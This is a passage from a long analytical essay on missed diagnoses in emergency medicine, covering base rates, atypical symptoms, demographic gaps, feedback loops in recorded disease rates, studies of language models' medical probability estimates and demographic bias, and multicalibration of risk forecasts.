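The critics are right about the totals, because a study with one death can't support a national estimate, and a narrower range doesn't add data. In their reply, Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) acknowledged that the evidence was imperfect, but argued that the variation between diseases, symptoms and groups of patients still showed room for improvement. Newman-Toker and colleagues issued errata and an addendum in August 2023. Lin and colleagues have a more reliable estimate for older Americans. Across ten dangerous conditions, they estimate that emergency departments had sent home 3.2% of patients in the nine days before they were admitted. The rate ranged from 2.1% for bleeding in the brain to 15.6% for spinal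 abscesses.

The physicians also objected to the definition of an error. They argued that an emergency doctor's job is to spot life-threatening illness and send the patient to the right place, and that the final diagnosis can come later. Figures in the review support them. One study found that 25.6% of patients in hospital with a heart attack had been admitted under another diagnosis, but the review estimates that emergency departments miss only about 1.5% of heart attacks. By the same standard, an AI advisor that thinks a patient probably has indigestion but insists on a heart test should not be counted as having missed a heart attack.

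The dispute over totals barely affects the comparisons between patients, which come mostly from other studies. The 2022 review by Newman-Toker and colleagues found that atypical or vague symptoms were the strongest and most consistent predictor of a missed diagnosis. The effect of age depended on the disease. Women and nonwhite patients often had a 20–30% higher risk, but many studies found no difference. For heart attacks, three studies found more missed diagnoses in women and about ten found no effect of sex. This makes Pope and colleagues' figure of 6.7 seem less reliable, although a study that compares all women with all men could fail to detect a problem confined to women under 55.

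### Accurate probabilities, unequal misses

Doctors may miss strokes in young people simply because such strokes are rare. In the 2014 study, Newman-Toker and colleagues acknowledge that some of these misses may reflect appropriate reasoning about how common stroke is at each age.

Suppose that 10% of one group and 1% of another have a disease. In both groups, a test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 8. A doctor investigates anyone whose probability of disease reaches an action threshold of 10%.

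| Per 10,000 people | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,000 | 100 |
| Ill, with a positive test | 800 | 80 |
| Healthy, with a positive test | 900 | 990 |
| Probability of disease after a positive | 47% | 7.5% |
| Probability of disease after a negative | 2.4% | 0.2% |
| Miss rate with a threshold of 10% | 20% | 100% |
| Miss rate with a threshold of 5% | 20% | 20% |

In the group where the disease is rare, even a positive result doesn't raise the probability of disease to the threshold for investigation, so the doctor investigates nobody and misses all 100 cases. Yet the doctor's probabilities are accurate, since 80 of the 1,070 people who test positive are ill. The doctor also uses the same test and threshold for both groups.

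Lowering the threshold to 5% makes the miss rates equal. The doctor now investigates 1,070 people in the low-risk group and finds 80 of the 100 cases. Nothing changes in the high-risk group, because the probability after a negative result there is still only 2.4%. In the low-risk group, 990 of the investigations are needless, about 12 for each case found, compared with about one for each case in the high-risk group.

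Whether equal miss rates are worthwhile depends on the harms used to set the threshold. A 10% threshold implies that finding a case does nine times as much good as a needless investigation does harm. If each needless investigation does one unit of harm, the 80 extra cases are worth 720 units and the needless investigations do 990 units of harm, so equal miss rates would leave the low-risk group worse off overall. A 5% threshold implies a ratio of 19, which makes the same 80 cases worth 1,520 units, more than the harm from the investigations. If doctors set the threshold too high for a disease, most of the resulting harm falls on patients in low-risk groups.

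A second piece of evidence can reduce missed diagnoses without changing the threshold. Suppose the doctor asks everyone with a positive test about a symptom that 60% of the ill and 30% of the healthy have, and that the answers are independent of the test. In the low-risk group, 48 ill people and 297 healthy ones report the symptom. Their probability of disease is about 14%, so the doctor investigates them and finds 48 of the 100 cases. A question with a likelihood ratio of only 2 therefore cuts the miss rate from 100% to 52%.

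If doctors use base rates correctly, we would expect them to miss a disease most often at the ages when it is rare. The 2022 review found some support for this. Doctors are more likely to miss a stroke in younger patients, and they seem more likely to miss appendicitis in older ones. But for heart attacks, some studies found more misses in older patients, some found fewer, and others found no difference.

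### Symptoms outside the textbook

A disease can also cause different symptoms in different people, so the evidence may be weaker or doctors may fail to recognise it. Harada, Kawamura and colleagues (2025) collected 56 papers on the subject in *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine*. All but one reported some link between atypical presentations and diagnostic errors or delays. However, the researchers only included papers that described such a link or looked for one, and some of those were reviews or surveys of doctors' opinions, so the agreement is weaker evidence than the count suggests.

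Only 34 of the papers defined "atypical" or explained how they measured it, and definitions differed even for the same disease. Harada and colleagues' own working definition included a patient's age, sex and race as well as symptoms and test results. That suits a broad search, but it puts a 35-year-old with textbook stroke symptoms in the same category as an 80-year-old whose only symptom is confusion. The base rate of stroke is low at 35 and higher at 80, but textbook symptoms are strong evidence of stroke and confusion alone is weak evidence.

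Their classification of symptoms into four types is more useful. *Primary* features are the textbook symptoms, such as chest pain in a heart attack. *Suggestive* features aren't classic but still bring the disease to mind, as sudden fluid on the lungs does for a heart attack. *Uncommon* features are known but infrequent, and *chameleon* features are typical of some other disease. A disease is hardest to recognize when the patient has only uncommon and chameleon features, as when a stroke causes only psychiatric symptoms. A chameleon feature will often have a likelihood ratio below 1 for the true disease, so even a doctor who reasons perfectly may suspect that disease less after seeing it.

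Unusual symptoms seem to matter more than age, sex or race. The table compares odds ratios for a missed diagnosis from Pope and colleagues, the 2014 stroke study and *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient*. The first row is an earlier result that the stroke study cites.

| Patients compared | Disease | Odds ratio for a miss | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only non-traditional symptoms, against traditional ones | Stroke | 43 | 15–125 |
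| Dizziness, against weakness or other motor signs | Stroke | 14 | 10–21 |
| Normal or unclear ECG, against an abnormal one | Heart attack | 7.7 | 2.9–20 |
| Women under 55, against other patients | Cardiac ischemia | 6.7 | 1.4–32.5 |
| Ages 18–44, against 75 and over | Stroke | 5.3 | 4.3–6.7 |
| Women, against men | Stroke | 1.3 | 1.2–1.5 |
| Black patients, against white patients | Stroke | 1.2 | 1.0–1.4 |

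The studies defined misses differently, so only large differences between the rows are informative. In the stroke data, 39.4% of strokes that cause dizziness go unrecognised, compared with 4.4% of those that cause motor signs, and no demographic gap is nearly as large.

Harada and colleagues include an experiment that supports the same conclusion. About 35% of doctors misdiagnosed a written case of a stroke with mild symptoms, while none misdiagnosed a typical case. Only 27 doctors took part, so the 35% is a rough estimate.

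The Swiss study behind the disputed 5.7% links atypical patients to diagnostic errors, but it doesn't show that unusual symptoms caused the errors. Emergency doctors rated how well each patient fitted the diagnosis they had given. When they rated a patient atypical, the odds that the final diagnosis would differ from theirs were three times as high, while age and sex made no detectable difference. However, a patient with the wrong diagnosis will often fit it badly, even if the real disease is causing its usual symptoms. The rating is still a good warning sign, and an AI advisor could similarly treat a poor fit with its leading diagnosis as a reason to look for another.

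Women with heart attacks have unusual symptoms somewhat more often than men. In a study of 434,877 heart attack patients that Harada and colleagues cite, women made up 49% of those without chest pain and 38% of those with it, so women had about 1.6 times men's odds of having no chest pain. But the patients without chest pain were also older, averaging 74 years against 67. The absence of chest pain may explain why doctors overlook heart attacks in elderly women, but it is a poor explanation for the misses in women under 55.

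Unusual symptoms and a low base rate together make a missed diagnosis more likely than either does alone. In the two-group example, suppose the disease causes milder symptoms in the low-risk group, so the test's sensitivity there is only 50%. The probability of disease after a positive result drops from 7.5% to 4.8%, just below the lower threshold of 5%, and the doctor again misses all 100 cases.

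Doctors can prevent some of these misses when better evidence is available. *Diagnostic Errors in the Acutely Dizzy Patient* reports that about 66% of patients whose acute vestibular syndrome came from the brain had no obvious neurological signs. A doctor who waits for slurred speech or a weak arm will therefore miss most of them. A trained examiner can find many of these patients with the HINTS eye-movement exam.

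### Prejudice and thinner examinations

Some patients may get less attention because of who they are. A doctor may take a young woman's chest pain for anxiety, or hurry through an examination because of a language barrier, and so miss the evidence that would have changed the diagnosis. In the two-group example with a threshold of 5%, a doctor who skips the test for a third of the low-risk group finds 53 of the 100 cases instead of 80.

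Records of what doctors did for each patient would be the most direct evidence of this. In the 2014 study, Newman-Toker and colleagues cite earlier findings that Hispanic patients had less thorough examinations for stroke, but call the causes of the racial gap unclear. The 2022 review describes a study in which women were less likely than men to get a diagnosis of heart attack, a catheter examination of the heart or the recommended drugs, even when they had cardiac chest pain and a raised troponin, so unusual symptoms can't explain the difference. Part of it could still be innocent, because other conditions also raise troponin and may account for more of the raised results in women.

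Base rates also don't easily explain racial gaps in stroke diagnosis. Stroke is more common among Black Americans than among white Americans of the same age, so a doctor who used base rates correctly should, if anything, miss fewer strokes in Black patients. But the relevant base rate is the one among people who come in with headache or dizziness, and it might not follow the same pattern. The gap is also small, with 18% higher odds of a missed stroke for Black patients.

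Some misses depend on the hospital more than on the patient. In the 2014 study, the odds of a probable miss were 45% higher in non-teaching hospitals than in teaching hospitals. They were also more than six times as high on days when an emergency department admitted the smallest share of its patients as on days when it admitted the largest. Base rates don't change that much from day to day. The researchers suggest that doctors on different shifts may have different thresholds for tests and admission, in which case the diagnosis of a young patient with a borderline probability could depend on which doctor is on shift.

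### Telling the explanations apart

Low base rates, unusual symptoms and poor examinations all produce high miss rates, so a high miss rate alone doesn't show why diagnoses were missed. Comparing patients with the same findings can partly separate these causes. Pope and colleagues' figures for young women and nonwhite patients come from an analysis that accounted for breathlessness and the ECG, so neither explains the gaps. But the analysis covered only people who had ischemia, so it doesn't show how rare ischemia was among young women with similar complaints. Doctors may therefore have been using a low base rate correctly.

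A doctor who estimates risk accurately and uses a single risk threshold for testing should never send home an untested patient at higher risk than one who gets tested. In *Diagnosing Physician Error*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2022) checked this for heart attacks. They trained an algorithm to predict each patient's risk and found cases where doctors' testing decisions didn't match it. They then used the patients' later health to determine whether the doctors had made a mistake or had known something the algorithm didn't.

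Doctors were testing low-risk patients who didn't benefit while failing to test some high-risk ones. No single testing threshold, high or low, can produce both errors, so correct use of base rates can't fully explain them. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found signs that doctors used too simple a model of risk and gave too much weight to symptoms typical of a heart attack, such as chest pain. This supports the idea that doctors compare patients with the textbook case, though the researchers call their evidence on the psychology only suggestive.

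A cruder version of this check compares how often investigations find disease in each group, and it gives the wrong answer. It assumes that a low rate means doctors are too quick to investigate that group. In the two-group example, the doctor uses the same 5% threshold for everyone, but investigations find disease 47% of the time in the high-risk group and 7.5% of the time in the low-risk group, which looks like favouritism towards the low-risk group. The useful comparison is between patients close to the threshold, and researchers need good estimates of individual risk to find them.

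Another approach is to remove the doctor's impression of the patient from the decision. The 2022 review describes a study of heart attacks with ST elevation, a distinctive ECG pattern. Under the usual system, women and patients over 75 waited longer for treatment. When ambulance crews could alert the hospital through a system to which physicians were blinded, the age gap disappeared and the sex gap narrowed.

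Hiding a patient's age and sex prevents both prejudice and the correct use of base rates, so it can't by itself show which one was affecting decisions. This case is more informative because ST elevation is such strong evidence that a patient who has it should be far above any sensible threshold at any age. Base rates therefore give little reason for delay, and the delays were probably errors of judgement. However, the new system may also have saved time in other ways, and something else must have contributed to the delays for women, because some of that gap remained.

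Older patients have a high base rate of heart attack, which should make misses less likely, but they often have no chest pain, which should make misses more likely. The studies in the 2022 review are split on whether older patients are missed more often, which suggests that both effects are real and that their balance varies between hospitals. In young stroke patients, unusual symptoms and a low base rate both make a miss more likely, which may be why the age gap is much clearer for stroke.

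The right remedy depends on why diagnoses are missed. Lin and colleagues cite efforts to catch more spinal abscesses that led to more testing but no better accuracy. If doctors are already weighing good evidence correctly and the disease is simply rare, extra scans are a poor remedy. But if doctors skip the eye examination in dizzy 35-year-olds, they can find more strokes just by doing it, without changing the threshold for a scan.

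## Where a language model's base rates come from and how accurate they are

If a doctor mistakes a young patient's stroke for a migraine and nobody corrects the diagnosis, the hospital records a migraine instead of a stroke, and the recorded rate of stroke in young people falls below the true rate. A language model adds another source of error because it learns mostly from text, and writers don't mention diseases and groups of people together in proportion to real cases. The model's base rate for a group can therefore reflect how common the disease is, how often doctors record it, or how often people write about it.

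The true rate of a condition can be hard to separate from the recorded rate, as it is with ADHD. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (Hansen and Kristensen-McLachlan, 2026) reports that doctors diagnose ADHD in roughly 1.6 to 2 males for every female. But doctors are more likely to overlook it in females or diagnose it late, and researchers increasingly question how much of the gap is real. Counting more diagnoses wouldn't settle this, because the count leaves out the people whom doctors overlook.

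### How missed cases lower the next estimate

Suppose a disease affects 10% of the patients in one group and 5% in another, with 10,000 patients in each. Doctors investigate anyone whose probability of disease reaches 10%, and an investigation always gives the right answer. Before investigating, they check for a strong sign and a moderate sign, and no patient has both. The strong sign appears in 40% of ill patients and 4% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 10. The moderate sign appears in 30% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. Patients with neither sign stay below the threshold.

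In the first round, the doctors know the true rates. In each later round, they use the rates the hospital recorded in the previous round.

| Round | Base rate used, first group | Cases found, of 1,000 | Base rate used, second group | Cases found, of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 700 | 5% | 350 |
| 2 | 7% | 700 | 3.5% | 200 |
| 3 | 7% | 700 | 2% | 200 |

At first, the doctors investigate everyone with either sign and find 70% of the cases in each group. In the second round, nothing changes for the first group. But in the second group, a moderate sign now raises the probability to only 9.8%, so the doctors stop investigating patients there who have it. They then find 40% of that group's cases, and its recorded rate settles at 2%. The disease is twice as common in the first group as in the second, but its recorded rate is three and a half times as high.

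The doctors apply Bayes' rule correctly throughout, and after the second round their records match their expectations. The size of the effect depends on the numbers. With a threshold of 5%, the second group's recorded rate would have stayed at 3.5%. If the strong sign's likelihood ratio had been only 5, even patients with that sign would have fallen below the 10% threshold in the third round, and the recorded rate would have dropped to zero.

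Real hospitals have some protection against this. Many patients with a missed stroke come back sicker and get the right diagnosis. Doctors also disagree about whom to investigate, so some find cases that others would miss. An AI advisor that gives the same advice everywhere removes some of that disagreement. The loop is probably worst for conditions that people can live with undiagnosed for years, such as ADHD. A hospital can correct for the loop by investigating a random sample of the patients it would normally send home. If the sample shows that doctors find only 40% of cases, a recorded rate of 2% means a true rate of 5%.

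### What a model learns from text

*Seeds of Stereotypes* (Hansen, Andersen and colleagues, 2024) measured how often text links 18 diseases with race and gender by counting words about race or gender within 50 words of a disease's name. The text came from RedPajama, a huge collection of web pages, books and papers that imitates the training text of an early Llama model. Of the words about race, 46% referred to Black people, who make up 12% of the US population, and 38% referred to white people, who make up 58%. Compared with real cases, the text linked Black people too often with every disease except hepatitis B.

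These counts are crude. "Black" is also a colour, and writers often mention a patient's race only if the patient isn't white. Only 8% of disease mentions had any word about race nearby.

GPT-4 didn't simply copy these proportions, either. The text linked Black people with hypertension slightly too often, but GPT-4 linked them far too often in the patients it invented. For Hispanic people with tuberculosis, the text and GPT-4 erred in opposite directions. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model may learn a strong association from a small part of its training text, or reach it indirectly, for example by linking a group with poverty and poverty with illness.

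Other models also depart from their training text. *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) looks at words such as "refused" and "cooperative" in ClinicalBERT, a language model for hospital notes. In 7 of 12 comparisons, the model linked a word with a racial group more strongly where the corpus linked them less, or the reverse. Chance alone would give about six. *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs* (2025) reports that models trained on different collections of text favoured different groups when prescribing opioids, often unpredictably. So inspecting the training text isn't enough to work out a model's base rates.

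Text is still a good source of medical knowledge. *Counting Clues* (2025) describes a simple program that ranks diagnoses by how often each appears in text alongside the patient's findings. The program can match a language model at choosing the most likely diagnosis. But ranking diagnoses correctly doesn't require accurate rates. A model that gives a virus a 60% probability and malaria 30% ranks them the same way as one that gives them 85% and 5%, though only the first model's estimates make a malaria test look urgent.

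### Stated rates and remembered rates

A model doesn't have to remember a base rate if the prompt states it. Wang and Redelmeier (2024), in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence*, asked GPT-4 to answer as 500 different clinicians and gave each one two versions of ten cases, written to trigger ten well-known biases. GPT-4 showed nine of them. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of answers when the case stated the risk as a chance of survival, but in 12% when it stated the same risk as a chance of death.

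Base-rate neglect was the exception. Wang and Redelmeier report that when GPT-4 was asked to interpret a positive result from a viral screening test, it allowed for false positives in 94% of answers to one version of the question and 93% of answers to the other. The versions differed in how common the disease was, according to *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025), a news report on the study.

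GPT-4 did less well when it had to supply the base rate itself. Rodman, Buckley and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence vs Clinician Performance in Estimating Probabilities of Diagnoses*, ran it 100 times on the five cases that Morgan and colleagues had given to practitioners. One was the textbook problem that states all the numbers, and GPT-4's median answer was the correct 2%, against 95% for the practitioners. The other four described a patient without giving a base rate. These are the median estimates before any test:

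| Condition | Supported by evidence | GPT-4 | Practitioners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 25–42% | 72% | 80% |
| Breast cancer | 0.2–0.3% | 1% | 5% |
| Cardiac ischemia | 1–4% | 3% | 10% |
| Urinary tract infection | 0–1% | 26% | 20% |

GPT-4's average error was smaller than the practitioners' in all four cases, partly because its answers varied less. But its median answer was right only for cardiac ischemia. In the last case, although the question mentioned a urinary tract infection, the patient had bacteria in the urine without an infection. Some practitioners noticed this, but GPT-4's answers apparently didn't account for it, so they were probably based on a base rate for the wrong group.

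GPT-4 started from a correct base rate for ischemia, 3%, but raised its estimate to 69% after a positive stress test, when the correct answer was between 2% and 11%. That increase implies a likelihood ratio of about 70, while the correct ranges imply a ratio of about 2 to 3. A model that relies on what it learned in training therefore needs accurate figures for the strength of the evidence as well as for the base rate.

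Smaller models did much worse with real patients. *Position Paper On Diagnostic Uncertainty Estimation from Large Language Models* (Gao, Myers and colleagues, 2024) describes a test in which Mistral-7B and Llama3-70B were given the vital signs and laboratory results of 660 hospital patients and asked how likely each patient was to have sepsis, an abnormal heart rhythm or heart failure. On average, the models gave a patient with the condition a higher probability than a patient without it 51% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing.

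The probabilities were also unstable. Llama's estimates for heart failure were off by 77 percentage points on average, but adding the patient's sex to the prompt cut the average error to 1 point. Sex can't be that informative about heart failure, so the wording of the prompt must have affected the estimates more than the information about the patient did.

These results are too old to be a fair guide to current models, and nobody seems to have published the same kind of test for the strongest models of 2026. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) includes GPT-5.4, but it tests how well models put risks into words, which doesn't require them to know the risks. GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for describing how likely an event was, while no model scored above 0.40 for describing how uncertain an estimate was. The Mount Sinai study of misleading details is more relevant. Details such as a trip or a job easily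 changed the answers of 2026 models, which suggests that their remembered rates are still unreliable. For now, it makes sense to look up a base rate and put it in the prompt, though the published figure is usually a recorded rate.

### The patients that models invent

Researchers have also asked models to invent patients, then counted the patients by race and gender. Zack, Lehman and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the potential of GPT-4 to perpetuate racial and gender biases*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 short case descriptions for each of 18 conditions. Of its patients with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that often affects the lungs, 966 were Black and 810 were Black women. Black people and women have a higher risk of sarcoidosis, but GPT-4 greatly exaggerated the difference. Among the multiple sclerosis patients whose gender it mentioned, 96% were women.

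Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, repeated the exercise with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before answering. They collected 36,000 descriptions and counted a condition as misrepresented if any race's share differed from US figures by more than 20 percentage points. They applied the same test to gender.

| Model | Conditions misrepresented by race | Conditions misrepresented by gender | Median excess of Black patients |
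|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (Zack and colleagues) | 67% | 67% | 15 points |
| o3-mini | 78% | 56% | 44 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 67% | 31 points |

With only 18 conditions, 67% and 78% differ by just two conditions. The last column is better evidence that the newer models exaggerated more. Docking and colleagues suspect that reasoning increased the exaggeration. In a sample of 20 descriptions, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning used phrases like "more prevalent in" to choose the patient's race or sex but included no actual rates. The sample is small, and both models date from early 2025.

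One objection is that the researchers asked for a case, and a model may reasonably give a typical case rather than a random one. If 60% of the people with a disease are women, a textbook author who needs one example can reasonably choose a woman. If a thousand authors do the same, none of their patients will be men, even though each choice is reasonable. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) makes a similar distinction for diagnosis. It separates excessive confidence in one answer from distributional miscalibration, its term for a systematic preference for common diagnoses over other plausible ones.

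The objection explains the gender results fairly well, since both newer models exaggerated the share of whichever gender has the disease more often. It doesn't explain all the results for race. For one condition, DeepSeek-R1's share of Black patients was 81 points above the true share, so the true share can't be more than 19%. The study's other four categories (white, Hispanic, Asian and other) therefore made up at least 81% of patients, so at least one of them was larger than the Black category.

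The models may instead have picked a group in which the disease is unusually common. Suppose a disease is three times as common in Black Americans as in other Americans. Black people are about 12% of the population, so they would make up only about 29% of patients. Writing about a Black patient every time confuses the chance that a Black person has the disease with the chance that a person with the disease is Black.

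However, these invented patients are also a poor measure of the base rate a model would use for a real patient. If GPT-4's sarcoidosis patients were a random sample of Americans with the disease, Black Americans would be about 200 times as likely as other Americans to have it. GPT-4 probably wouldn't have given that figure if asked for the ratio.

The patient descriptions can still do harm if a medical school teaches from them or a developer trains another model on them. Rewording the request may not help much. When Zack and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider how common each disease was in different groups, the proportions of patients from each group barely changed. When they told it to avoid bias, it described too many women and Black patients for every disease.

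### The same case with a different patient

A more direct test is to change only the patient's race or sex in a clinical case and see whether the diagnosis changes. Zack and colleagues tested GPT-4 this way on 19 teaching cases, running each version 25 times. They chose cases in which race and sex shouldn't affect the list of likely diagnoses. In seven of them, changing race or sex significantly affected where GPT-4 ranked the correct diagnosis.

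One of these cases was a sexually active teenager with a sore throat caused by infectious mononucleosis. GPT-4 ranked mononucleosis first for every white patient, but for only 84% of Black men and 64% of Hispanic and Asian men. For the others, it ranked gonorrhoea of the throat first. In another case, a blood clot in the lungs, it ranked the clot first for everyone. It ranked panic and anxiety slightly higher for women than for men, between seventh and eighth place rather than about ninth.

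A larger study from September 2026 seems to show that the problem persists. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) took 150 questions from American medical licensing exams and added six different opening phrases to each, giving the patient's race and sex. Across six models, the added phrase changed the answer in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons with the original question (20.3%). The rates they list for individual models run from 16% for MedGemma 27B to 59% for OpenBioLLM 8B. These rates average 36%, not 20.3%, so they must measure something else, probably the share of questions on which at least one of the six phrases changed the answer.

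The study can't show that race or sex caused the changes in answers. If a question didn't open with the patient's age, the added phrase made the patient 45, regardless of the rest of the question. One prompt begins "A 45-year-old white male presents with a 25-year-old woman", and garbled wording like this might well change an answer by itself.

Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, and Purkayastha and colleagues used a setting that makes this happen. If a model gives one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, two runs of the same prompt will disagree 18% of the time. The researchers ran each original question ten times, so they could have measured how often the answers changed, but they don't report it.

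*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) cites an earlier study in which six models gave different answers to an identical prompt between 2.5% and 23.7% of the time. The 20.3% figure falls within that range.

Their own study measured this background rate. They gave 17 models 56 cases of patients in pain, varied the patients' race and sex, and collected 58,080 answers in November 2026. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the 1,386 differences between patients was significant. Changing the patient's race or sex changed the answer only slightly more often than rerunning the same prompt did, typically by half a percentage point. On the 50 cases written by a clinician, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points out of 10. The opioid results are less conclusive because the data can't exclude differences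 of up to 16 percentage points in how often some models offered them.

Young and Matthews also came close to a false discovery. When they indicated race and sex only by name, one model, Gemma 3 12B, seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's. Most of the difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. The other, Todd Walsh, got much the same ratings as everybody else. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency triage with 9,346 pairs of cases, includes a good check for this problem, which is to swap names within the same race and gender, such as Keisha for Aaliyah. These swaps shouldn't change the model's answers.

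Results from other studies are mixed. Young and Matthews cite triage audits in which changing the patient's gender changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers. They also cite an audit that checked answers against real patients' outcomes and found harmful changes when the notes mentioned homelessness, substance use or a psychiatric history, but not when they changed race, language or insurance. A test of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, found no demographic effects. The evidence for large racial effects in recent models is therefore weak, though most of the models in these two 2026 studies were not the strongest available, and finding no effect for pain doesn't rule one out for diagnosis.

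Pain ratings also differ from diagnoses in whether the patient's group should matter. A model should give a broken leg the same pain rating whoever the patient is. But some diseases are more common in one group, so a model that never changed its probabilities between groups would be ignoring base rates. If a disease is twice as common in women as in men, changing the patient from a man to a woman should double its odds, assuming the symptoms are equally informative in both.

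Such a change should seldom alter the leading diagnosis. Suppose a model gives a man a 60% chance of one disease and a 25% chance of another that is twice as common in women. For a woman with the same symptoms, the ratio goes from 60:25 to 60:50, so the first disease is still more likely. The leading diagnosis should change only when the two diseases are close in probability, and then to the one that is more common in the patient's group. Zack and colleagues looked for this pattern in GPT-4 but found that the model wasn't consistently better at ranking the correct disease first in groups where that disease is more common.

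## Calibration across a population, within a group and for one person

Nobody can check a 2% risk against one patient, who will turn out to be either ill or well. Checking it takes many patients. If a model gives 10,000 people a 2% risk and 200 of them are ill, its forecast is *calibrated*, which means that its probabilities agree with the observed frequencies. Formally, for every value *v* that the model uses as a forecast:

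share who are ill, among people given the forecast *v* = *v*

An AI advisor needs calibrated probabilities because it compares them with an action threshold. But calibration is a weak requirement. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) imagines a place where it rains every second day. A forecaster who says 50% every evening is calibrated, and so is one with a crystal ball who always correctly says 0% or 100%. Telling them apart requires looking at a subset of days, such as the odd-numbered ones. If it rains on all of those, the first forecaster's 50% is far too low for them.

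### A calibrated forecast that fails 100 people

If the 10,000 people include a subgroup of 100 in which 30 are ill, the 2% forecast is still calibrated overall, but it understates the subgroup's risk by a factor of 15.

Developers usually train and evaluate a forecast on its average error. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of (forecast − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for someone who is ill and 0 for someone who is not. If the forecast is 0.02 for everyone, each of the 200 ill people contributes 0.98² and each of the 9,800 others contributes 0.02², for an average of 0.0196.

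Now suppose the developer raises the subgroup's forecast to the correct 30%. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, prove that correcting a group's average forecast in this way lowers the squared error by exactly:

group's share of the population × (error in its average forecast)²

Here that is 0.01 × 0.28², or about 0.0008. The average score falls from 0.0196 to 0.0188, an improvement of 4%. On a fresh sample of 10,000 people, the score has a standard error of about 0.0013, so sampling error could easily hide the change. A developer who scored both forecasts on the same people could probably detect it, but would first have to think of the subgroup.

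The correction matters much more to patients. If doctors investigate anyone with a risk of at least 10%, they investigate nobody under the original forecast and miss all 200 cases. Under the corrected forecast, they investigate the 100 people in the subgroup and find 30 cases, or 15% of the total. The squared error doesn't reflect this because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Many overlapping groups

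An obvious remedy is to check calibration separately for women, men, the young and the old. That can still miss large errors. In this made-up population, a 2% forecast for everyone passes all four checks:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 75 of 2,500 ill (3%) | 25 of 2,500 ill (1%) | 2% |
| 50 and over | 25 of 2,500 ill (1%) | 75 of 2,500 ill (3%) | 2% |
| All ages | 2% | 2% | 2% |

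Yet the forecast is wrong for every combination of age and sex.

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues proposed a stricter standard, *multicalibration*, in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). The developer chooses a large collection of groups, which may overlap, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes. In each group, the people who receive a forecast of *v* must have an average risk within a small tolerance of *v*. The definition exempts a small share of each group, because some forecasts go to very few people. The groups only have to be large enough to measure and recognisable from the data in advance, so they don't have to involve race, sex or any other sensitive attribute.

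The researchers also give an algorithm for reaching this standard. It starts by giving everyone a 50% risk. It then searches each group for people with roughly the same forecast whose actual rate of illness is too far from it, and shifts their forecasts by the difference. It repeats the search until it finds no such gaps, because correcting the forecasts for young women can introduce errors in those for women in general. A developer can correct the groups in any order, including worst first.

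These corrections can't keep undoing each other forever, because each one lowers the squared error by the amount in the formula above. If every correction covers at least 1% of the population and fixes an error of at least 5 percentage points, it lowers the squared error by at least 0.000025. Starting from 0.0196, at most 784 such corrections are possible.

For the same reason, applying multicalibration to an existing model reduces its accuracy only slightly, if at all. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove this, and also prove that if multicalibration changes the forecasts a lot, they become more accurate. Equal miss rates are a different goal, which usually conflicts with calibration.

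### The price of small groups

The amount of data the algorithm needs grows with the logarithm of the number of groups, so going from a thousand groups to a million only about doubles it. The size of the smallest group matters far more. In Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' guarantee, making that group a tenth as large multiplies the data needed by about 32.

Small groups require a lot of data collection because rates from small samples are imprecise. The 100 people in the subgroup are easily enough to show that 2% is wrong, but a developer has to collect data on about 100,000 people to get 100 from a group that makes up 0.1% of the population. Partial pooling helps only if the small group resembles the larger one.

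Greater accuracy also takes much more data. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that halving the error takes about eight times as much data for multicalibration, compared with four times for overall calibration. The 2017 guarantee, converted to the same measure of error, would have required about 128 times as much. The eightfold increase applies to the hardest collections of groups, which grow as the permitted error shrinks. For a short, fixed list of groups, the increase is still only fourfold, because a developer can count the cases in every combination of groups.

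The error measure in that proof weights each group's error by the group's size. The 28-point error for the 100 people would count as 0.0028, so a model could make that error and still meet a tolerance of 0.003. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues measure the error within the group, which protects small groups better. A developer who calls a model "multicalibrated" should therefore say which groups the claim covers, how small they are and how the developer measured the error.

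### Why no dataset certifies one person's risk

The smallest possible group is one person. Suppose the model gives everyone in the subgroup a 30% risk, and 30 of the 100 turn out to be ill. Each of them may really have had a 30% risk, or 30 may have been certain to be ill and the other 70 certain not to be. The data would look the same either way. Roth and colleagues make this point about rain, and it holds for any number of people, as long as each has only one outcome.

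*A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (2015) applies similar reasoning to offenders. It treats a group's risk as the average of its members' individual risks, and knowing who reoffended isn't enough to fully determine those individual risks. In one category of a scale for predicting violence, 35% of 116 offenders reoffended. That figure estimates the category's average risk, and individual members' risks could be much higher or lower.

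Learning more about the person doesn't solve the problem, because adding facts shrinks the reference class until it contains only that person. Dawid gives the example of estimating the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months.

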